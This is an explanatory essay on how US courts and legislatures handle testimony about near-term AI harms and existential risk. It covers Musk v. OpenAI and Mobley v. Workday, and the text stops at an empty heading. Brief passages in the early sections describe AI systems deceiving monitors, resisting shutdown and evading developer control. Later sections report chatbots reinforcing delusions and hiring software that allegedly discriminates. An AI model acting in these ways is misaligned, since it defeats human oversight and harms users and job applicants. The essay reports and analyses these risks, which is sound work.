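# Near-Term Harms from AI and Existential Risk in Court and Legislative Testimony

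## The two kinds of danger and the two places where witnesses describe them

Witnesses who testify about artificial intelligence (AI) in courts and legislatures describe two kinds of danger. Some talk about harm that AI systems are doing now, such as software that screens out job applicants because of their race or age, faked videos of politicians, or a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. Others warn that AI could one day kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. Sometimes one witness does both within a few minutes. Most of this testimony is American, because most of the litigation is. A Senate committee will put almost anything an invited witness says on the record, but a trial judge may keep the same words from the jury.

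### Near-term, catastrophic, existential

Near-term harm is damage that AI systems already in use do to people who can be identified or counted. A typical case is hiring software that ranks older applicants below younger ones with the same record. The applicants can be identified, and a statistician can compare the rejection rates of the two groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) places biased hiring at the bottom of its severity scale, alongside self-driving car crashes and leaks of personal data. The scale ranks harms by how far the damage spreads, so a crash ranks low even though the damage may be total for the person in it.

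Catastrophic risk is the possibility of a very large disaster, such as mass deaths, which humanity might survive. An example would be a terrorist group using AI to design a new pathogen that kills tens of millions of people. Definitions vary so widely that a scientist and a legislator can both say "catastrophic" and have thresholds in mind that differ by millions of people. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, or severe disruption of the social and political order. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come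 from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, applies the term to anything that threatens to end Earth's intelligent life early or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and a future in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have permanently lost any real say over where civilization is heading. Some papers, including *Dimensional Characterization*, treat existential risk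 as a subset of catastrophic risk. Humanity can recover from other catastrophes, as Europe did after the Black Death, but not from an existential one.

The standard example is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list three conditions for this. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving their monitors or resisting shutdown, and a tendency to use it. Somebody would also have to deploy them with enough access to do damage. Some experts think the result could be extinction. Others find that implausible, either because they doubt AI will ever have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch problems first.

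### When it happens and how bad it gets

"Near-term" refers to when a harm arrives, while "existential" refers to how bad it is and whether anyone can recover. People nevertheless use the two words as opposites, as if every enormous harm were far off.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers' definitions of those terms mixed four separate matters of degree: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects are felt, how certain they are, and how extreme. Mixing them causes misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on their coming soon. Etzioni had answered a claim about severity with evidence about timing, and a witness could easily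 make the same mistake.

A harm from AI can be both near-term and, in some experts' view, possibly catastrophic. Chatbots already produce false information every day. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimated a 12.8 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 18.1) that false or misleading information inadvertently produced or spread by AI systems would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. The figure is an average of opinions, not a measured frequency.

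The overlap with existential risk is more speculative. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a sudden, "decisive" catastrophe, the kind people associate with superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down institutions until they can no longer recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explores a related idea, examining how existing and near-term systems shift power among states, large companies and the public. If these accounts are right, today's misinformation could be an early stage of an existential catastrophe. But as Sienicki and Sienicki insist, evidence for one step in such a sequence is not evidence for the whole. Someone still has to show that the harm would spread and that attempts to stop it and recover from it would fail.

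The two dangers also differ in the kind of evidence behind them. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media. Researchers rely more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory when they study risks that depend on future capabilities. Legislatures and courts handle that difference in opposite ways.

### Testimony before a legislature

Politicians choose who speaks at a hearing. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains in *Senate Committee Hearings: Arranging Witnesses* (2026) that witnesses testify to a Senate committee by invitation, though the committee can subpoena those who are reluctant. Staff often interview potential witnesses beforehand. Committees generally try for a range of views, but they may invite people from only one side. Minority-party members have the right to call their own witnesses on at least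 one day, but they rarely invoke it formally because the parties usually agree on the witness list. Committees may also invite a celebrity to attract press coverage.

Witnesses normally file a written statement at least a day before the hearing and then summarize it aloud. According to the service's companion guide, *Senate Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2026), committees seldom limit the length of the written statement. No one tests its reliability before it enters the record, so a witness who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent need not explain how they arrived at that number. Most committees rarely require an oath at hearings on legislation, though sworn testimony is more common at investigations and confirmations.

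Members then ask questions, which staff have often drafted. Some Senate committees give each senator five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. *House Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2015) describes House rules that entitled every committee member to five minutes with each witness and let committees allow more. A member can get a striking sentence out of a witness in five minutes but can rarely examine a forecast in detail, though senators can send further questions in writing. The House also had a "truth in testimony" rule, which required witnesses from outside government to disclose their federal grants and contracts. These disclosures help members judge a witness's interests, but not whether the witness's claims are correct.

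Testimony creates a public record and sometimes leads to a bill, as with California's Senate Bill 53. In the law's findings, the legislature cites testimony from its own hearings as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk. Another finding speaks of "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities" that lead to hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. Based on these findings, the state now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators can act on a possible harm, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

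### Testimony in a civil trial

In an American civil trial, each side calls its own witnesses, who testify under oath and then face cross-examination by the opposing lawyer. Because courts value cross-examination, they distrust hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the federal district court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) excluded documents about two state attorneys general's decisions on OpenAI's restructuring, partly because neither side had called anyone from those offices who could be cross-examined. A Senate committee could freely have printed the same documents in its hearing record.

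Courts also separate two sorts of witness. A fact witness reports what they saw or lived through, as parents did when they told senators in 2025 about their children and chatbots. An expert witness gives opinions based on specialist knowledge. According to the drafters' notes to the federal evidence rules (GovInfo, 2023), witnesses must qualify as experts only when they give testimony of a kind traditionally left to experts. A mother therefore needs no credentials to describe what her son typed and how he changed, but her lawyer will need a psychologist or similar expert to say that the chatbot's design causes dependence in adolescents generally. Legislative hearings don't enforce this distinction, so a company executive can testify about both what happened last year and what may happen in 2035.

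For experts the federal gate is Rule 702. DiCello Levitt's *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* gives the wording in force since December 2023. The party offering the expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that four conditions hold:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury (or a judge sitting without one) to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
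- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* traces the modern rule to three Supreme Court decisions of the 1990s. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which gave the test its usual name, told judges to consider factors such as whether the method is testable, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it errs and whether the field accepts it. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) let judges reject a conclusion that goes too far beyond its data. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the inquiry from scientists to engineers and other experts. Judges assess whether testimony is reliable, not whether they agree with it. In the Musk case, the court said the issue with a damages expert was whether his method was unreliable or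 his facts and data insufficient. The judge's duty continues after the expert takes the stand. ALFA International's *The Standards for Admission of Expert Testimony* points out that a judge must strike testimony in which an expert overstates an opinion.

A forecast of human extinction, unlike a blood test, has no known error rate, because the event has never happened. The lack of an error rate does not bar every opinion about AI risk. An expert can explain how a system works or what researchers have observed without estimating the probability of extinction, and long experience in a field can itself support an opinion.

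Rule 403 is a separate test that applies to all evidence. It lets a judge exclude even relevant material if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Talk of extinction is an obvious candidate for exclusion, because jurors who believe that a company is risking their children's lives may stop caring whether it broke the particular promise at issue. Both rules were an obstacle for Stuart Russell, Musk's expert on AI safety.

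### What the plaintiff has to prove

After a judge admits expert testimony, the plaintiff in an ordinary civil case must still persuade the jury that the claim is more likely true than not, which people often describe as a probability above 50 percent. The judge applies the same test under Rule 702, but to the expert's reliability. The danger itself need not be that likely to happen. A plaintiff could in principle prove, as more likely than not, that a company created a 10 percent danger. Under injury law, the plaintiff would then have to show whom the danger has hurt.

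The ordinary injury claim is negligence, which has four elements. The defendant owed the plaintiff a *duty* of reasonable care. The defendant *breached* that duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable person or company would have. The breach was the *cause* of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened otherwise and was a foreseeable sort of result. The plaintiff suffered *damage*. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg, for example, she could argue that the manufacturer owed people on the road reasonable care, that it released the car although its tests showed the software missing pedestrians at dusk, and that better software would have braked. Every element can be disputed, causation usually the most, but a jury has something to examine for each. When a disaster has not happened, there is no damage and no event whose cause a jury could examine.

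A federal court will also ask whether the plaintiff has standing, the right to bring the case. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff must have a concrete injury of their own that has happened or is imminent, that traces back to the defendant's conduct, and that a court ruling would probably remedy, whether with money or with an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). Fear of a future injury can suffice, but only if the injury is close and likely enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and human-rights groups who expected the government to intercept their calls lacked standing, because the injury they feared depended on a series of guesses about what officials and judges would do. A rejected job applicant who blames the screening software can cite an injury that has already happened, while someone who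 sues over extinction must defend a long series of predictions. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some allow cases that a federal court would dismiss.

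## The Musk v. OpenAI trial: which dangers a jury was allowed to hear

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk as its main funder, and he left its board in 2018. The defendants were OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, which Musk accused of helping them. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk brought two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first means, roughly, using a charity's assets for something other than its purpose, and the second means keeping gains one has no right to. Musk wanted the defendants to hand up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to unwind the for-profit business and remove Altman and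 Brockman from their posts.

OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, the for-profit AI company he launched in 2023. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury of nine. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge.

### Why a dispute about a charity involved AI safety

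A jury can decide whether someone misused a charity's assets without deciding whether AI is dangerous. But Musk's lawyers wanted to talk about the danger because it explained why OpenAI's nonprofit form mattered. They argued, roughly, that it is risky to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In their account, a company that owes its investors a return has more reason than a charity to rush and to treat safety as a cost, so OpenAI gave up the protection that Musk had paid for when it turned to profit.

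Musk made the middle step of this argument himself. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he told the jury that the path to safety was for the people building AGI to be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns." Jurors might well discount that claim because Musk owns a rival company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, could make the same point as an outsider. He had co-written a widely used AI textbook and testified on AI to the Senate in 2023.

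Even if jurors believed all of this, they would have learned only why a donor might care about nonprofit status. Musk still had to prove that OpenAI's leaders had made him a commitment and broken it.

### The "doomer" motion

Before the trial, OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell's testimony. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* quotes the motion. In it, the company's lawyers described Russell as a "prominent AI doomer" who had made a career of warning in public lectures that AI might kill off humanity. They dismissed his views as "dystopian," "speculative" and "alarmist," and argued that fears about AI companies racing at the expense of safety were irrelevant to the case.

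The Midas Project, a civil society group, accused OpenAI of a double standard. In 2023 Altman and Russell had both signed a public statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman had also said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. OpenAI's own charter warns that late-stage AGI development could become a race without adequate safety precautions. The Midas Project was not a neutral observer, since it had criticized OpenAI's restructuring and OpenAI had served it with a sweeping subpoena in the same case, demanding its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees.

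The accusation is fair as a criticism of OpenAI's wording, because the company's chief executive signed the 2023 extinction statement and OpenAI is badly placed to call the same worry alarmist. It is weaker as an argument about evidence. Someone can believe that governments should take extinction seriously and still think one professor's forecasts don't belong in a trial about a charity. The 2023 statement gives no probability of extinction and no method for estimating one.

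OpenAI's argument about relevance is harder to defend. The company told the court that a race at the expense of safety was irrelevant, but Musk accused it of abandoning the mission stated in its charter, and the charter describes such a race as a danger.

### The ruling of March 25

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the motion on March 25, 2026, in the same order of the United States District Court, Northern District of California, that kept out the attorneys general's documents. Russell had summarized his testimony as four opinions:

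- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without investment and further progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction.
- AI companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks.
- If nobody deals adequately with the risks, they could become catastrophic.

The judge first found Russell qualified to speak about AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it. He had studied the field for nearly fifty years and published extensively, including on safety. She then considered OpenAI's objections one by one.

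OpenAI objected to Russell's opinions on AI's transformative power and its risks mainly on grounds of relevance, because he had offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. The judge replied that his opinions could still help jurors decide whether the company had breached its charitable commitments by pursuing profit, and that they related directly to Musk's theory of the case. She also saw no unfair prejudice, since Musk had started a for-profit AI company of his own. Presumably she meant that any alarm Russell raised about commercial AI labs would affect how jurors saw both sides.

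The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that Russell's opinion about incentives rested only on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. She pointed to his long experience, his policy work and his role in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and cited an appeals court decision that had accepted forty years in an industry as a sufficient basis for expert testimony. Russell had also cited the huge private investments in AI as evidence that the incentives exist.

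The court did not admit Russell's opinion about catastrophe. The opinion was a cautious sentence without numbers, but his report also cited probabilities that AGI would cause human extinction. (The order uses the term "artificial generative intelligence," apparently by mistake.) OpenAI objected that these figures were unsourced hearsay that Russell had not analyzed himself. At a pretrial conference on March 13, Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own opinion.

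The judge's ruling rested mainly on that concession. She quoted an appeals court's rule that an expert cannot serve as a "conduit or transmitter" for other people's hearsay. If Russell had told the jury that some researcher put the chance of extinction at 20 percent, OpenAI's lawyers could not have asked that researcher where the number came from, and Russell, who did not vouch for it, could not have defended it. The judge also held under Rule 403 that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, its danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as proof.

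The judge's reasons concerned where the numbers in the catastrophe opinion came from and how they might affect a jury. The order does not find that AI poses no risk of extinction. OpenAI had called the opinion speculative, and the judge repeated the word when she described the company's argument, but she did not adopt it in her own reasoning.

The order left a gap, however. Its Rule 403 reasoning applied only "to the extent" that the opinion depended on the probabilities, yet the judge excluded the whole opinion. She also admitted Russell's view that AI carries "substantial" risks of malfunction without saying how large a malfunction he could describe before it counted as a catastrophe. Musk's lawyers tried to use that gap in the trial's first week.

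### The argument of April 30

Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, had prepared a slide for Russell's testimony that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. On the morning of April 30, before the jury came in, OpenAI objected that the slide violated the March order. Molo said the judge had barred only testimony that put a number on the likelihood of extinction, and that Russell could still refer to the risk. The judge told him that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all. The Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, has the fullest account of the argument.

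Molo protested that OpenAI presents itself as a company devoted to AI safety while trying to stop the jury from hearing about extinction, which he called a real risk. "I believe that you believe that," the judge answered. She found it ironic that Musk was developing the same technology. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, quotes her telling Musk's lawyers that he was "creating a company that is in the exact same space" despite these risks, and that people don't want to put humanity's future in his hands. Explaining why she was limiting the topic, she said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

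NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) has the longest quotations from the exchange, including Molo's warning that "we all could die because of AI." The article needs some care because it gets the judge's name wrong and quotes her as accusing Musk of "eviscerating" a company, where Ortutay's account has "creating." But the three accounts agree on the substance. NTD also reports that the judge acknowledged that AI carries risks and said Russell could testify to the ones she had "found credible."

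Accounts differ slightly on how far the instruction went. The Piedmont Exedra describes a limit on Russell, while Ortutay reports that the judge told the parties not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity for the rest of the trial.

In her written order in March, the judge objected to the catastrophe opinion because it relied on borrowed probabilities. When Molo offered to drop them, she still refused to allow the opinion, this time because the jury was there to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

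### Whether a documented forecast could have got in

Suppose Musk had called a different expert who had made her own estimate of the probability of extinction, published her method and was ready to defend the figure under oath. She might have surveyed several hundred AI researchers, or built a model and stated each of its assumptions.

Such a witness would have answered most of the hearsay objection. Another part of the March order supports this. The judge excluded deposition testimony that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article, because no trial witness had written it. She allowed testimony about an *Economist* article that two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had written, because lawyers had questioned them about their own words. A forecaster who testified about her own forecast would be in much the same position as Toner.

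A rough estimate can also satisfy Rule 702 if the expert can show how they reached it. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. At OpenAI's valuation at the time of the trial, $852 billion, the two ends of that range are more than $200 billion apart. The judge still found that Wazzan had adequately explained the estimate, which he based partly on Musk's share of the funding before Musk left in 2018.

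An extinction forecaster would have had more trouble showing that than Wazzan, who could start from a record of who paid what. A survey of AI researchers records only what they believe, which is at best indirect evidence of how likely extinction is. American courts often admit consumer surveys in trademark cases, but there the jury has to determine what shoppers believe, because the question is whether they confuse two brands. A model would have a similar problem, because it would rely on assumptions that nobody can check against a track record, such as the chance that a future system resists shutdown. OpenAI would have argued, citing *Joiner*, that the forecaster's conclusion went too far beyond the data, and a judge could reasonably have ruled either way.

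In this trial the forecaster would probably have failed even with a more reliable number, because it would not have made the chance of extinction any more relevant to whether OpenAI's leaders broke a commitment to a donor. Molo's slide came close to testing this, since he offered to talk about catastrophe without the disputed numbers and the judge still said no. The best evidence to the contrary is the judge's remark about risks she had "found credible," which suggests that she still had reliability in mind, but only NTD reports it. A documented forecast would have a better chance in a lawsuit about AI's dangers themselves, and some plaintiffs have tried to bring such a lawsuit.

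### What Russell told the jury

Russell took the stand on Monday, May 4, and Musk's side had about 30 minutes to question him. He spent most of that time on harms already happening. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists them as racial and gender discrimination, job displacement, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis.

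TechYes' *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026), a copy of a live post by a reporter for The Verge, describes part of Russell's testimony. He began with risks to individuals, saying that discrimination by algorithms is much more widespread than people expect and that chatbots can reinforce delusions, such as a user's belief that Vladimir Putin is an alien. He then turned to risks to society and said that computer science students were already having trouble finding work, a trend he expected to accelerate. As he continued, OpenAI's lawyer objected that this was speculative. The judge asked Musk's lawyer to move on, but the lawyer then asked about jobs again, and the judge sustained another objection. When Russell discussed cyberattacks and mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, OpenAI's lawyer had the remark struck from the record as outside the scope of his testimony.

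These objections concerned unemployment, which most people consider a near-term harm, rather than extinction. The jury did hear about unemployment, but Russell met resistance once he moved from what graduates face now to what he expected later. He had the same difficulty, on a larger scale, with his opinion about catastrophe.

Russell had more freedom to testify about incentives. According to Local News Matters, he argued that AGI would be worth so much that companies have an enormous incentive to build it first, and that whoever does could pull increasingly far ahead. A few early movers might end up controlling most of the world's economic activity. With that at stake, safety may become "a secondary consideration." Russell said that how to make AI systems safe is still "an unsolved scientific problem," and that until someone solves it, each company feels it has to stay in the race.

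This was the part of Russell's testimony most useful to Musk, because it tied the pursuit of profit to danger. It also came close to the subject the judge had forbidden. According to the Associated Press, Russell described the winner-take-all struggle as itself a threat to humanity. Permanent control of the world economy by a few companies could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even if nobody died. Despite the ban on "extinction" and "catastrophe", the jury heard some of the underlying argument in economic terms.

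Little of this was specifically about OpenAI. Twenty minutes into the 30-minute testimony, the reporter in the courtroom called it a generic overview of AI risks. The judge had ruled in March that Russell could testify without examining OpenAI's safety practices. He could tell jurors that companies in a race tend to neglect safety, but they would have to learn from someone else whether OpenAI had neglected it or had broken a promise by entering the race.

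OpenAI's side gave a different account of how profit had affected the mission. Brockman, who testified the same day, said the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth as much as $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world.

During cross-examination, a lawyer applied Russell's argument about incentives to Musk. The lawyer told Russell that Tesla, Musk's car company, was trying to develop AGI, and asked whether the same financial incentives would apply to Musk. Russell said he didn't know whether Tesla was doing so, but that if it was, "then, yes." (Local News Matters names the questioner as Robert Kry, one of Musk's own lawyers. That is probably a mistake, since the opposing side conducts cross-examination.) The question was effective because OpenAI could argue, without disputing anything Russell had said, that if profit makes AI companies reckless, it does so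 at Musk's companies too.

Jurors also learned what Russell was paid. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he charged $5,000 an hour and received roughly $250,000 in all, which implies about 50 hours of work and was about a fifth of his annual earnings. American litigants routinely pay their experts, and Russell had been giving similar warnings for years. The fee is not evidence that he was wrong, but it gave jurors a reason to wonder about his independence. Members of Congress get less of this information because the House disclosure rule did not cover payments from private parties to witnesses.

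### What Musk said about extinction

The jury had already heard about the end of humanity from Musk, the plaintiff. On April 28, his first day on the stand, he said that AI "could kill us all," as Fortune (2026) reported, and used the *Terminator* films to illustrate the bad outcome and *Star Trek* the good one. He called AI a double-edged sword, saying it might also cure every disease and make everyone wealthy. He predicted that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year.

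The Associated Press wrote that Musk had skirted the judge's guidance. But he made his remark about killing us all two days before the judge argued with Molo, and the March ruling on catastrophe concerned Russell's expert testimony.

There was also a legal reason to treat the two men differently. Musk was a fact witness. He said that he had set up OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first. Musk's fear in 2015 helped explain why he gave the money and what he thought he was paying for, so he could describe it whether or not it was well founded. If Russell had said the same thing, he would have been offering a scientific opinion, and the jury might have believed it on his authority.

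The result was still strange. The nine jurors heard Musk, a billionaire with a competing product and no method behind his claim, say that AI might kill everyone. They could not hear a milder warning from a professor who had studied AI for nearly fifty years. Perhaps jurors can treat Musk's statement as his opinion, but Rule 403 exists because judges doubt that jurors always make such distinctions. Hearing that AI "could kill us all" is hardly less frightening because the speaker is describing his motives.

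William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, challenged Musk's sincerity rather than his fears about AGI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports the most damaging exchange. Musk said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and, when Savitt asked, agreed that xAI had that risk too. He added that he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit, not to for-profit AI companies as such. That position is coherent, but it makes the danger of AI less important to the case and the alleged broken promise more important.

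Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card," he replied, "Why would it be a card?" The term informally refers to a developer's document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, and xAI publishes an equivalent. Musk, like Russell, could tell the jury little about the safety of OpenAI's actual products.

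Musk's own chatbot, Grok, drew little criticism in that first week. It had posted racist messages and generated sexual images of real people without their consent, which are clear near-term harms. Savitt only hinted at this, suggesting that the training data contained racist and sexist material. Axios speculated that OpenAI and Microsoft were either saving the subject for later or avoiding it because the law on chatbots' behavior is unsettled. The March order had allowed evidence about xAI's structure and its competition with OpenAI, but the judge had warned that she would not permit a mini-trial about xAI.

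### A verdict about dates

On May 18 the jury sided with OpenAI. It found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The legal ground was the statute of limitations, a deadline for bringing a claim. In Microsoft's version of the argument, Musk had three years to sue from the time he knew he had a claim. He had added Microsoft to the case in November 2024, so his claim would be too late if he had known of it before November 2021. On cross-examination, Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen showed Musk a Twitter post of his from September 24, 2020, which said that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." Musk replied that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still on mission, and Cohen, having established the date, asked no further questions.

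The jurors decided the case on timing, so their verdict does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, let alone whether AI is dangerous. It also does not show what they thought of Russell. If Musk's lawyers challenged the exclusion of the catastrophe opinion on appeal, they would have to explain how it could have changed the result, since nothing Russell might have said about extinction is relevant to when Musk found out what OpenAI was doing.

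## Discrimination by hiring software: Mobley v. Workday

Stuart Russell could tell the Musk jury about algorithmic discrimination without showing that any particular program had discriminated. Since suing Workday in February 2023, Derek Mobley has been trying to show that its software discriminates. Many large employers use the software to handle job applications, and Mobley says it screens out people who are Black, over forty or disabled. By early December 2026 no jury had heard the case, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco had not decided whether the software discriminates. Her rulings so far concern whether applicants can sue a software company for such discrimination, under which laws, and in how large a group.

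### The applicant and the software

Lin summarized Mobley's account in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's platform and been rejected every time. He applied for one of them, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 that morning. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract work he was already doing there.

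A similar email, which arrived on a weekend night, convinced him that no human was reading his applications. "I'm smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing the fire," he said in an interview quoted in Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*. As a fact witness, Mobley can testify about what he sent and when the answer came, but not about what the software did in between.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features the lawsuit now concerns. Candidate Skills Match compares a resume with a job posting and grades the match from "strong" to "low." Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job. Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people worth considering again. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

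According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by lawyers who defend employers, the plaintiffs argue that these tools rely on historical hiring data. If a company has mostly hired young people, software trained on its records may learn to prefer resumes like theirs, even without a date of birth. Mobley's resume gave 1995 as his graduation year, and the name of his college suggested his race. Workday denies all the claims. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, a spokesperson said the tools assess only job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring.

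### Why applicants can sue a software vendor

Mobley sued Workday, where he had never applied to work, rather than the companies that turned him down. This was a problem because he relied on three federal laws that mainly regulate employers: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which covers race and sex, among other things), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not allege enough to bring Workday under any of these laws. He rewrote it, and in July 2024 she let the main part proceed.

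Lin started from the wording of the three statutes, which all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If a company hands a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, to an outside firm, that firm can itself be liable. Lin saw no reason to treat the firm differently because it uses software to reject applicants.

Lin reasoned that if an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly does take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. At the hearing, Lin had also asked about a vendor that secretly built its tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer who knew nothing about this could not be liable for intentional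 discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable without the agency theory.

Lin dismissed two other parts of the complaint. The judge ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it screened applicants but did not find them, and that Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, which requires more than knowing that a tool has unequal effects. That left the disparate impact claim, which requires no proof of intent. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Lin decided only whether Mobley had a plausible case.

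Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the theory on control, its weakest point. An agent normally acts under the control of whoever engaged it, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's algorithms, so a vendor might argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang replies that the *right* to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, override individual results or end the contract. This seems a reasonable reading of agency law, but it creates a difficulty for the plaintiffs later, because applicants to different employers will have less similar experiences if each employer has more control over the software.

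### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people join by signing up. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from September 24, 2020 onward and were "denied employment recommendations." Under Lin's definition of that phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, with a result other than a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

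Workday objected that the applicants differed too much to sue together, since some were unqualified and others had received interviews. Lin answered that the injury was having to compete on unequal terms. A slow runner can complain about having to start ten meters behind, whether or not they would have won an even race. On this view, applicants whom the AI marked down have standing to seek an injunction if they intend to keep applying through Workday. They don't have to show that they would have got any job. Claims for money are harder, and an applicant's qualifications could matter in those claims.

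Workday also told the court that employers had used its platform to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, so notices might reach hundreds of millions of people. That figure is rough and ignores the limits in Lin's definition. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In July 2025 she expanded the group to include applicants whom the HiredScore features had assessed. The deadline for joining was March 7, 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, and a little over 15,000 people joined.

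All of this was preliminary. The test for sending notices is easy to meet, and Workday could ask Lin to break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence.

### The rulings of 2026

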